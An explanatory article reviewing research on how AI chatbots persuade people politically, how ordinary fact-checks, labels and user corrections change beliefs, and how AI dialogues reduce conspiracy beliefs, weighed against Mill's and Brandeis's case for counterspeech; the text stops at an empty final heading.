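# Counterspeech and restriction as answers to AI-driven persuasion

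## How AI persuades, and the two ways of answering it

Counterspeech and restriction are the two broad ways of answering false or harmful speech. Counterspeech answers it with more speech, such as a correction, added context, a counterargument or a warning. Restriction stops people or machines from producing, showing or spreading it, through laws, platform rules or the design of a model. Philosophers and judges developed most of the arguments over which to use with books, newspapers and public meetings in mind. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have reopened the question. They learn from text and reply in ordinary language, and a few minutes of conversation with one can measurably change a person's political opinions. Researchers have used chatbots to talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

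AI persuasion is influence on a person's beliefs or actions through AI-generated content. Much of it is unobjectionable. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide well. In the paper's example, a fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise is persuading a client rationally, while one who shames the client's body is manipulating them.

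The same coach may do both in one session, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. Their definition of manipulative output does not require intent, so a chatbot that misstates facts by accident can still fall under it. They also treat manipulation as wrong regardless of its results, so a chatbot that frightens someone into a true belief has still manipulated that person. Rational persuasion can also cause harm. For example, someone persuaded by excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal may not know about the child's allergy.

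### What counts as restriction and what as counterspeech

Legislatures restrict AI persuasion by banning manipulative or deceptive AI content, and platforms do so by removing posts or showing them to fewer people. Developers can restrict the model itself, either by training it to decline a request (a refusal) or by putting it under a truth constraint, which is an instruction or trained disposition that lets it argue, but only with accurate claims.

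Counterspeech includes ordinary fact-checks and, more recently, dialogues in which a chatbot debunks a false claim by arguing against that specific claim with evidence. It also includes replies that chatbots post under social media threads, and Community Notes, the short sourced corrections that appear under posts on X once raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. Labels and warnings count as counterspeech because they don't block anything. So does an advisory model, a second AI that watches a conversation and warns the user of manipulation, because the user can read the warning and carry on. Reducing a post's reach is restriction even though the post stays up, because the platform has decided that fewer people will see it.

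Mistakes in restriction can also be harder to notice than mistakes in counterspeech. A mistaken correction leaves the original claim available for readers to compare, but a mistaken removal or refusal often leaves them nothing to compare, and the person who lost something may never find out.

### The classic case for more speech

The standard defence of counterspeech comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion robs everyone, including the people who reject it. The opinion may be true, and a censor who is certain that it is false is claiming infallibility. It may be mostly false but contain some truth that the prevailing view lacks. Even if the prevailing view is wholly right, people who never hear it contested come to hold it as a "dead dogma", with little idea of its grounds. In Mill's view, people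 learn why a true opinion is true by answering false ones.

Justice Louis Brandeis brought the argument into American law in *Whitney v. California* (1927). The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Anita Whitney, who had helped found California's Communist Labor Party, under a state law against advocating political violence. Brandeis voted with the majority on procedural grounds, but his separate opinion, joined by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, set a far stricter test for punishing speech. He wrote that if there is time to expose falsehood through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence", and that only an emergency could justify suppression. American judges still reason this way, including in cases about AI-made political content.

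The argument rests on four assumptions, only one of which is explicit in Brandeis's opinion. The first is that the reply reaches the same people as the original. It usually does in a town hall or on a newspaper's letters page. But a chatbot conversation has an audience of one, and a critic who wanted to rebut it would not know what was said.

The reply also has to come in time, as Brandeis explicitly said. Mill similarly conceded that although a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

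Counterspeech also needs truth to have some advantage over falsehood once people hear both. Truth need not win every exchange, but if false claims persuade as well as true ones, more speech only means more of each. Mill was more cautious on this point than many who cite *On Liberty*. He called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat. He claimed only that, over the ages, someone will usually rediscover a true opinion, which is little help to voters who must decide within days.

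Finally, listeners have to trust the person who replies enough to hear the reply out. Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who really believed them. A model that argues for whichever side it is told to does not meet that description, however good its arguments are.

### Points, percentages and standardised effects

Whether AI persuasion strains these assumptions depends partly on how strong it is, and researchers report its strength in several easily confused ways. In most experiments, people rate a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Suppose that confidence in a false claim averages 80 before and 64 after, while a control group stays at 80. The conversation has lowered confidence by 16 belief points, or 20 per cent of its starting level (16 ÷ 80). If the standard deviation of people's scores, the usual measure of their spread, is 32, the standardised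 effect is 0.5 (16 ÷ 32). Researchers write the standardised effect as *d* or *g* and use it to compare studies with different scales.

Percentages can also make small differences between persuaders look large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models instructed to use facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models instructed only to be persuasive. The difference was 2.26 points on a 100-point scale (10.60 against 8.34). The baseline is also worth checking. The manuscript that *Science* accepted says that a chat with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, but it gives the gain as 2.94 points on a base of 6.1, which is 48 per cent.

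### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which stance to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. Participants rated their agreement with the stance before and after, and the effect is the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers estimate an average effect of 9.4 points. For the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, they estimate 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed with the stance.

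They also measured what makes a model more persuasive. Contrary to common fears, personalisation, in which the model receives the participant's opinions or demographic details, added only 0.43 points, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added about 1.6. Post-training, the adjustment developers make after that initial stage, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different post-training differed by 3.5 points. The researchers then built a scoring model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift opinion, and had the chatbot send the best of at least twelve candidates. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

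The Llama result points to a problem with refusal rules in commercial chatbots: they don't affect a small model that anyone can download, retrain and run on a laptop. Commercial chatbots also seldom refused in the political experiments that tracked refusals. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked seven models from four companies to argue about immigration and the minimum wage. In their first experiment, the models complied in every conversation. In the second, a Claude model once declined to take a side and presented both instead.

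The evidence is mixed on whether a conversation with an AI persuades people more than a static message does. In the *Science* experiments, people who read a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved by 6.1 and 6.9 points respectively, and conversation added roughly three points to each. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two studies broadly agree on tailoring, and their findings on conversation may conflict less than they seem to, since a three-point gain takes a large sample to detect.

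Opinions about candidates moved less than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates, then measured how far apart the two groups ended up on a 0–100 preference scale. The gap was 2.9 points among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 10.0 among 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election, and 9.9 among 2,118 Poles before the 2025 presidential election. Because the chatbots argued for opposing candidates, each accounts for about half the gap if they were equally persuasive.

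The shift was larger among opponents than among supporters. In Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, co-author Gabriela Czarnek reports that in the US, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. The effect probably depends a good deal on how settled people's opinions are. On a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelics, Lin and colleagues found a gap of 22.7 points between people who had talked with a "yes" chatbot and those who had talked with a "no" chatbot, but the estimate comes from only 193 people, none of whom had strong views beforehand.

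Whether these effects are large depends on what else sways voters. The article in Science in Poland puts the American effects at roughly four times those of campaign advertising in 2016 and 2020, but it takes the advertising figures from other studies with other participants. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues made a direct comparison by randomly assigning people to a chatbot, a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, or an unrelated video. They measured the share of people who supported the chatbot's position at all, rather than belief points, so their measure counts someone who moves from neutral to mildly in favour but not someone who moves from strongly to mildly opposed. On university tuition for undocumented immigrants, the chatbots raised that share by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5.

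That is the benchmark's only direct comparison between chatbots and a video advertisement. On the minimum wage, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. The researchers took the advertising effect from one of their earlier experiments and reweighted it to fit the new sample, which gave 5.9 points against 13.6 for the chatbots. Their second experiment, in November 2025, had no advertisement. So four models beat a video on one issue and probably on another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were never compared with one. A seven-turn conversation also takes far more attention than a video of under a minute, and a campaign cannot count on getting that attention.

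Human persuaders are a harder test for AI than videos. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against people competing for cash prizes. The AI beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. It stayed ahead of the debaters even after they had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have said in their place. The AI did no better than the debaters when it wrote about 50 words per message and took about 90 seconds over each, as they had. A volunteer who wants to answer a chatbot in real time faces the same limits on speed and length.

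Most of the effect fades. In the *Science* experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when they went back to their participants after five to ten months. This fading helps to meet Brandeis's condition, because a false belief that fades by itself leaves time for a reply. It helps less in the week before a vote, when the effect of a conversation only needs to last until people vote.

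All these participants were taking surveys. In Lin's experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *How do AI models persuade?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose researchers led the *Science* study, notes that there was little evidence of such systems being used for malicious persuasion at scale, and that people may not choose to sit through long political conversations. A chatbot's effect on what people think can also be unrelated to its effect on what they do, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' summary of earlier work. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested actions directly in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

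### Whether facts do the persuading

If AI persuades by giving people evidence, much of its persuasion is rational and the natural reply is better evidence. The *Science* paper supports this reading. Of the eight strategies, telling the AI to use facts worked best, while moral reframing and deep canvassing, a technique of sympathetic listening, did worse than simply telling it to persuade. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

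Lin and colleagues tested the idea with the opposite instruction, telling some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the 10.0-point gap between the two groups shrank by 5.9 points. In Poland, the 9.9-point gap shrank by 7.7 points, or 78 per cent.

Chen and colleagues found nothing of the kind overall. They reused the fact-based prompt from the *Science* experiments word for word, and across all models it did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. Their November results, in percentage points of added support for the chatbot's side, differ sharply from model to model:

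| Model | Plain instruction to persuade | Instruction to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small next to their margins of error. The loss for GPT-5 looks more reliable because GPT-4.1 had shown a similar one in August, from 17.1 to 12.7. The researchers also had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Using named sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change, while suggesting a concrete action outside the chat, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. These findings are correlational, and a chatbot may well suggest a phone call because the person already seems convinced.

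These findings can be partly reconciled. Barring a model from using facts is different from asking it to use more, and a model that may not mention any fact might argue badly, as Chen and colleagues point out. A model that already uses plenty of evidence may also gain little from being told to use more. The slowed-down AI of 2026 does not settle the question, because the limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 but also made its output shorter and slower. In the same study, human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or listening did as well as those who relied on facts. The safest reading is that chatbots are much less persuasive without facts, but that adding more facts does not reliably make them more persuasive.

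The factual claims that models use to persuade are also not always accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate 466,769 claims and checked a sample of its ratings against professional fact-checkers. They found 81 per cent of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

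This does not mean that lying works better. When the researchers told a model outright to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. AISI suggests that a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker ones. In all three countries of the *Nature* study, the chatbots that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for the opponent, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

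Listeners in the 2026 experiments did not seem to notice false claims, which is a problem for counterspeech. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims left people feeling as well informed as true ones did. But nobody in those conversations argued the other side, so the experiments did not test Mill's argument, which was about what happens when somebody answers back.

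In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian data, by contrast, Lin and colleagues found that general trust in AI was the best predictor of how far a person moved. AI is also less effective at correcting people when they distrust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds to talk people out of economic misconceptions, with instructions not to fabricate evidence. It persuaded them less when they believed it was politically biased.

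## What ordinary fact-checks do to belief

An ordinary fact-check is a short written correction that is the same for every reader. It is a useful baseline for AI corrections because a chatbot that changed beliefs no more than a fact-check does would need some other advantage, such as reaching more people.

In the usual experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read a correction or not, then ask everyone how strongly they believe the false claim. *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, by Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, reports such an experiment with 3,847 Americans in January 2021. About half of them read a shortened Associated Press article debunking five of Donald Trump's claims about fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Everyone then rated three false and three true statements on a four-point scale. The article lowered belief in the false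 statements by 0.20 (*d* = 0.18), equivalent to about 7 points on a 0–100 scale, and raised belief in the true ones by 0.12. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved political opinions by a similar number of points in the *Science* experiments, though those measured opinions about policy rather than beliefs about facts.

This kind of comparison shows how much a correction reduces belief, but not how much of the misinformation's influence remains. Researchers can measure both by introducing the false claim themselves. In *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Simmons (2025) imagines a study that shows people fake evidence that eating ants cures COVID. Suppose that belief in the cure averages 10 out of 100 beforehand, 50 after the fake evidence and 30 after a correction. The correction effect is the drop from 50 to 30, or 20 points, which is half of the increase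 caused by the fake evidence. The misinformation persistence effect is the remaining gap between 30 and the original 10, also 20 points.

### The dispute over science corrections

In 2023 the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of attempts to debunk false claims about science. They concluded that these attempts "were, on average, not successful". After they corrected some coding mistakes, the average across 75 studies and 245 effects was *d* = 0.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26, so they could not rule out an average effect of zero.

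Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this null result to Chan and Albarracín's averaging method, which gave the persistence effects a minus sign and pooled them with the correction effects. In the ants example, this means averaging +20 and −20 to get zero. Any correction that undoes exactly half of the misinformation's effect will score zero by this method, however many points it moved people. Simmons had made the same objection a few months earlier by comparing the correction to a diet. Someone who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five has still lost weight, but counting the five pounds not lost as −5 and averaging them with the five lost gives zero.

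Both kinds of effect are clearly different from zero when they are analysed separately. Simmons reanalysed the data and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, used a slightly different statistical model and found a correction effect of 0.39.

They nevertheless defended the pooling. They define debunking as showing that a claim is false, not merely reducing belief in it, so a tie between correction and persistence does not count as success. Pooling also let them use all the experiments, only 28 per cent of which measured both effects. Finally, the pooled data showed no consistent sign of publication bias, even though researchers who study corrections seem to leave ineffective ones unpublished and those who study persistence seem to leave weak persistence unpublished.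 This last argument is not very reassuring, because two opposite biases can cancel out in an average and still leave both estimates unsound.

Chan and Albarracín have a stronger case about the size of the effect. The effect they found for corrections about science is far below the 1.14 to 1.33 that they and others reported in a 2017 meta-analysis of debunking in general, and a small drop in belief may be too little to change anyone's attitudes or behaviour. Neither side disputes that corrections usually reduce false beliefs without eliminating them.

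The two teams disagree about how much the 2023 article misled people. Butler and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that cited it and judged that 18 had used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing for science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín recounted and found six. Much of the gap comes from papers that called debunking ineffective based on the pooled figure. Chan and Albarracín exclude these because they cited the debunking effect, not the correction effect, but few readers would have known the difference.

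Simmons would not cite even the separate averages, because the studies behind them differ too much for an average to be meaningful and some of the effect sizes may be invalid. Correcting an unfamiliar story minutes after planting it is much easier than changing a belief people have held for years, so a chatbot can look better or worse than "fact-checks" depending on which studies are in the average. Individual experiments with similar claims and participants are a better comparison.

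### How long corrections last

The effect of a fact-check fades quickly. During the 2020 US election campaign, the political scientist Alexander Coppock and colleagues ran eight experiments with 17,629 people and questioned them again later. Their 2023 article reported that 66 per cent of the initial effect remained after one week and 50 per cent after more than two. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to about 49 and 34 per cent. The margin of error for the second figure runs from slightly below zero to 76 per cent, so the data no longer support the claim that the effect lasts more than two weeks.

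The old percentages were left over from an earlier version of the analysis, and the only statistical support for the two-week claim came from a model that used answers from the wrong survey wave. Of the six issues that the researchers followed for more than two weeks, only one still showed a detectable effect, and that correction, about whether Trump had said "Good" to the separation of children, had barely faded. The average of 34 per cent therefore doesn't describe any of the six very well.

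The errata also raise the estimated effect of fact-checks on feelings towards the people and institutions in the claims, from the published figure of under a quarter of a point to 0.80 points. Fact-checks still moved factual beliefs about thirteen times as much, so someone can accept a correction about a politician and like that politician almost as much as before.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Carey and colleagues (2022), in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, found that gains in the United States and Great Britain disappeared within weeks, even when people saw corrections repeatedly. But *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom that still had a detectable effect after two weeks. AI persuasion also fades, but over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.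 The topics and measures differ, so this isn't a fair comparison, but there is no sign that ordinary corrections outlast the persuasion they might need to counter.

Corrections fade partly because people forget them. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated statements again a month after reading corrections. Their beliefs drifted back towards the starting level to the extent that they no longer remembered the correction. The political environment also contributes, because a fact-check usually appears once while politicians and sympathetic media may repeat the false claim for years. *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) gives the example of Barack Obama's birth certificate. When Obama released the full document in April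 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had returned to its earlier level.

Reminders can slow the fading of a fact-check's effect. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people. The first used real claims about politicians that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, and most of the effect had gone after two weeks. In the second, people read corrections of two misleading claims, that Trump planned to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police. The researchers randomly varied how much time passed before the next measurement and sent some participants accuracy reminders. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, these asked people to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, without repeating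 the whole fact-check. The effect weakened after about five to seven days without reminders, but people who received them were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks.

A prompt that adds no new evidence can only help if people still have the correction in memory. That fits the explanation in *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) that people stop readily thinking of a correction without necessarily forgetting it. Two weeks is still a short time for a belief that may last years, and someone has to send the reminders.

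### Warning labels and short replies

A correction can be as short as a warning label. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter have all put such labels on posts that professional fact-checkers rated false. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 Americans judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw labels on most of the false posts, and the rest saw no labels. The labels reduced belief in the false posts by 27.6 per cent and willingness to share them by about 25 per cent.

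Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, labels reduced belief by 12.9 per cent and sharing by 16.7 per cent. Distrust therefore cuts the labels' effect on belief by about half, and their effect on sharing by a smaller proportion. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) lists several possible reasons why labels still work on this group. Some people may trust fact-checkers' competence but object to which claims they choose to check. Others may worry about their reputation if they share something with a warning on it, or may look harder at a headline after seeing a label. Readers who look harder don't need to trust the fact-checker's verdict, only to treat it as a reason to check the headline themselves.

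These were survey experiments, in which people could say they would not share a post without having to act on their answer. Evidence from real platforms is consistent with these results but harder to interpret. *Fact-checking works*, by Maldita.es, cites Meta's figure that at least 53 per cent of Facebook and Instagram users in Europe who are about to share a post decide against it after seeing a warning. Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, takes part in Meta's programme and so has an interest in the result. The percentage also doesn't show how many users would have decided against sharing without the warning, for example if the app had only asked them whether they were sure.

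Replies from ordinary users change beliefs less. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw the posts alone, another saw a short comment debunking each of four false posts, and a third saw the same kind of comment with a preview of a news organisation's fact-check. Participants rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 3. The table gives the change in belief relative to the group that saw no comments.

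| Country | Comment only | Comment with fact-check link |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.08 (5.7%) | −0.10 (6.9%) |
| India | −0.08 (5.0%) | −0.16 (10.8%) |
| United Kingdom | −0.01 (1.2%) | −0.07 (8.2%) |

Only the Indian result with a link was statistically significant, at about 5 points on a 0–100 scale. Adding the link made no reliable difference across the three countries combined. The researchers collected the data in March 2021. British participants hardly believed the false posts to begin with, so there was little room for corrections to reduce belief. Participants also couldn't click on the links, so the experiment did not test the effect of reading the full fact-check. Altay and colleagues expect larger effects from corrections that a platform selects and displays prominently, such as Community Notes.

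Detail probably helps too. Lavigne and colleagues read earlier research as showing that a detailed debunking reduces false beliefs more than a bare denial or a "false" tag. That is one reason to expect a chatbot to have some effect, because it can keep supplying detail for as long as a person has objections.

### What became of the backfire effect

For about a decade, many people thought that corrections often strengthened the beliefs they were meant to correct. If that were true, there would be little case for counterspeech of any kind. The idea came largely from a 2010 article by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who ran five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read mock news stories in which a politician made a dubious claim, with or without a passage correcting it. In two of the experiments, the correction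 increased belief in the claim among the students most inclined to accept it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

In his 2021 article, Nyhan mostly tries to correct how others interpreted that result. Journalists and researchers had taken it to mean that facts generally make people hold their beliefs more firmly, although three of the five experiments showed no such effect. Other researchers then ran a large replication and found no backfire. Nyhan and Reifler joined them for a further study, in which a correction of a Trump statement about crime worked on supporters of both candidates. Nyhan now considers the effect "extremely rare in practice". In the 2021 election fraud study, which Nyhan and Reifler also co-wrote, the fact-check improved people's ability to tell true from false statements whatever they thought of Trump.

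Some apparent cases of backfire, in which a correction strengthens belief in a false claim, are probably measurement error. *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) found that backfire appeared more often on questions that people answered inconsistently when asked twice. If answers vary randomly, some people will seem to believe a claim more after a correction even though the correction had no effect on them.

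Another worry was that a correction, by repeating a false claim, might make the claim more familiar and therefore more believable once people had forgotten the correction. Repetition does make claims seem truer, but according to Wahlheim and colleagues, rigorous studies have not found that repeating a claim in a correction raises belief above its original level. In the month-long experiment they describe, belief in the corrected claims partly returned but never rose above where it had started. Fact-checkers therefore have little reason to avoid stating the claim they are correcting.

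### Few people look for fact-checks

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers showed people the correction. Outside experiments, readers usually have to find corrections themselves, and most don't. Nyhan cites browsing data from the weeks before the 2016 US election, when only 3 per cent of people who had read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

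Lavigne and colleagues found a similar gap around the 2020 election. They used an LLM to classify the web pages that 1,596 Americans had visited on their computers and phones, leaving out social media. About half of the participants saw nothing about election fraud. Biden supporters read an average of 14.3 articles that challenged fraud claims, and Trump supporters, who were more likely to believe the claims, read 3.5. The two groups consumed similar amounts of news overall, but Trump supporters read less about election fraud, and the outlets they used to read about it challenged the claims less often. Few of them would have come across the fact-check that had worked on them in the experiment.

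Graham and Porter (2025), in *Increasing Demand for Fact-Checking*, tried to get more people to read fact-checks. A fact-checker's partisan reputation made little difference to whether people would read it. Appeals to civic duty, social pressure and very small payments all worked, including among the people who consumed the most misinformation. Labels and comments don't require people to seek out fact-checks because they appear next to the claim, but Altay and colleagues note that some major platforms have recently cut back the systems that display fact-checks automatically.

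People say they would check doubtful claims more often than browsing records suggest they do. In the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* (2025), many respondents said they would use fact-checking websites, though few people visit such sites routinely. People with little formal education were much less likely to name them. Among those who could not place themselves on the political left or right, 29 per cent did not know what they would do. Adults under 35 named fact-checkers about as often as older people did, but were much more likely to say they would ask an AI chatbot.

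## Debunking through dialogue with AI

Fact-checkers write one article for everybody, so they can't address each reader's reasons for believing a claim. This is a serious weakness against conspiracy theories, because committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it mistaken, and two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), suggested that corrections had failed with such people because the corrections were too shallow and answered the wrong arguments. A chatbot can ask people for their reasons and reply to those.

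Many psychologists thought instead that conspiracy theories give people a sense of control, certainty or uniqueness, and that believers protect the theory because they need it. If that were the full explanation, better evidence would do little to change their minds.

### The 2024 experiments, step by step

The researchers ran two main experiments with American adults, whom they recruited online and paid. Both followed the same steps:

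1. Participants described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory that they found credible. On the next page, they set out the evidence or events that had led them to believe it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, condensed each answer into a one-sentence statement of the theory, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher.
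3. The researchers randomly assigned about 60 per cent of participants to a debunking conversation. The rest chatted with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.
4. In the debunking conversation, the model received the participant's reasons and rating, along with an instruction to persuade that person out of the theory in simple language. The two went back and forth for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI.
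5. Participants rated the same statement again. In the first experiment, they also rated it ten days and two months later.

The control group has unrelated chats because step 2 selects people for their high ratings. These people tend to give slightly lower ratings the second time by chance alone, and the control group shows how much of the fall is due to chance.

In the first experiment, belief in the debunking group fell by 21 per cent of its starting level, against 1 per cent in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the belief scale. In the second, belief fell by 19 per cent in the debunking group and 3 per cent in the control group, a difference of 12.3 points. The figure of "about 20 per cent" comes from these relative falls. Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the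 scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

The effect barely faded in the two months after the conversation. Average belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points over that period, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. GPT-4o's political persuasion lost more than half its effect within a month, and ordinary fact-checks during the 2020 campaign lost about half of theirs within a week. Costello and colleagues take the durability as a sign that participants had thought the arguments through. The subject matter may also have helped, because the theory participants discussed most often was about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and few people regularly hear new arguments about it. Only the first experiment included these follow-ups, so there is less evidence for the effect's durability than for the immediate effect.

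Beliefs that the conversations did not cover also changed. In the first experiment, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in them fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. After two months, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level. Among theories that participants already believed, average belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's drop shows how much ratings can fall just because the analysis selected theories that participants believed at the start.

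The researchers also hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias. That is far better than the 81 per cent accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in political persuasion, but the tasks were different. The debunking model was arguing for conclusions supported by a large public record, built up over decades of investigation into old conspiracy theories. The political models had to argue for the assigned stance, whatever it was. The check was also small, given that the experiments produced well over a thousand debunking conversations.

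There is less evidence on what happens when the participant is right. In 1.2 per cent of cases, the participant named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The conversation did not reliably change belief in these cases, and the researchers report that the effect differed from that on false theories. But the margin of error, from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise, is too wide to tell how often a chatbot instructed to debunk would talk people out of a true belief.

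### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the article, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal looks into them. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a summary from the journal's publisher, other people had trouble reproducing some of the exact numbers because the analysis code had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The researchers had reported the problems to the journal themselves the month before the notice, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello said that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

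On 29 September 2026, the researchers posted corrected data in the article's public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). After the correction, 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second pass the screening, and the primary analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the dialogue. The original article counted 2,190. The corrected summary still reports a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months and extended to other theories. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so some may change slightly. *Science* does not appear to have issued a final notice.

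A corrected analysis still relies on the original participants, so new experiments are a better test of whether the effect is real. Several have found it. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. A team in the Netherlands and Germany with no ties to the original researchers found an effect of 7.9 points on theories about COVID-19, less than half of the 16.8 points in the first 2024 experiment. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found 13.1 points in a later experiment with GPT-5.2. The original figure is the highest of the three, so someone planning to use such a chatbot should probably expect a smaller effect.

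### Comparing the chatbot with other methods

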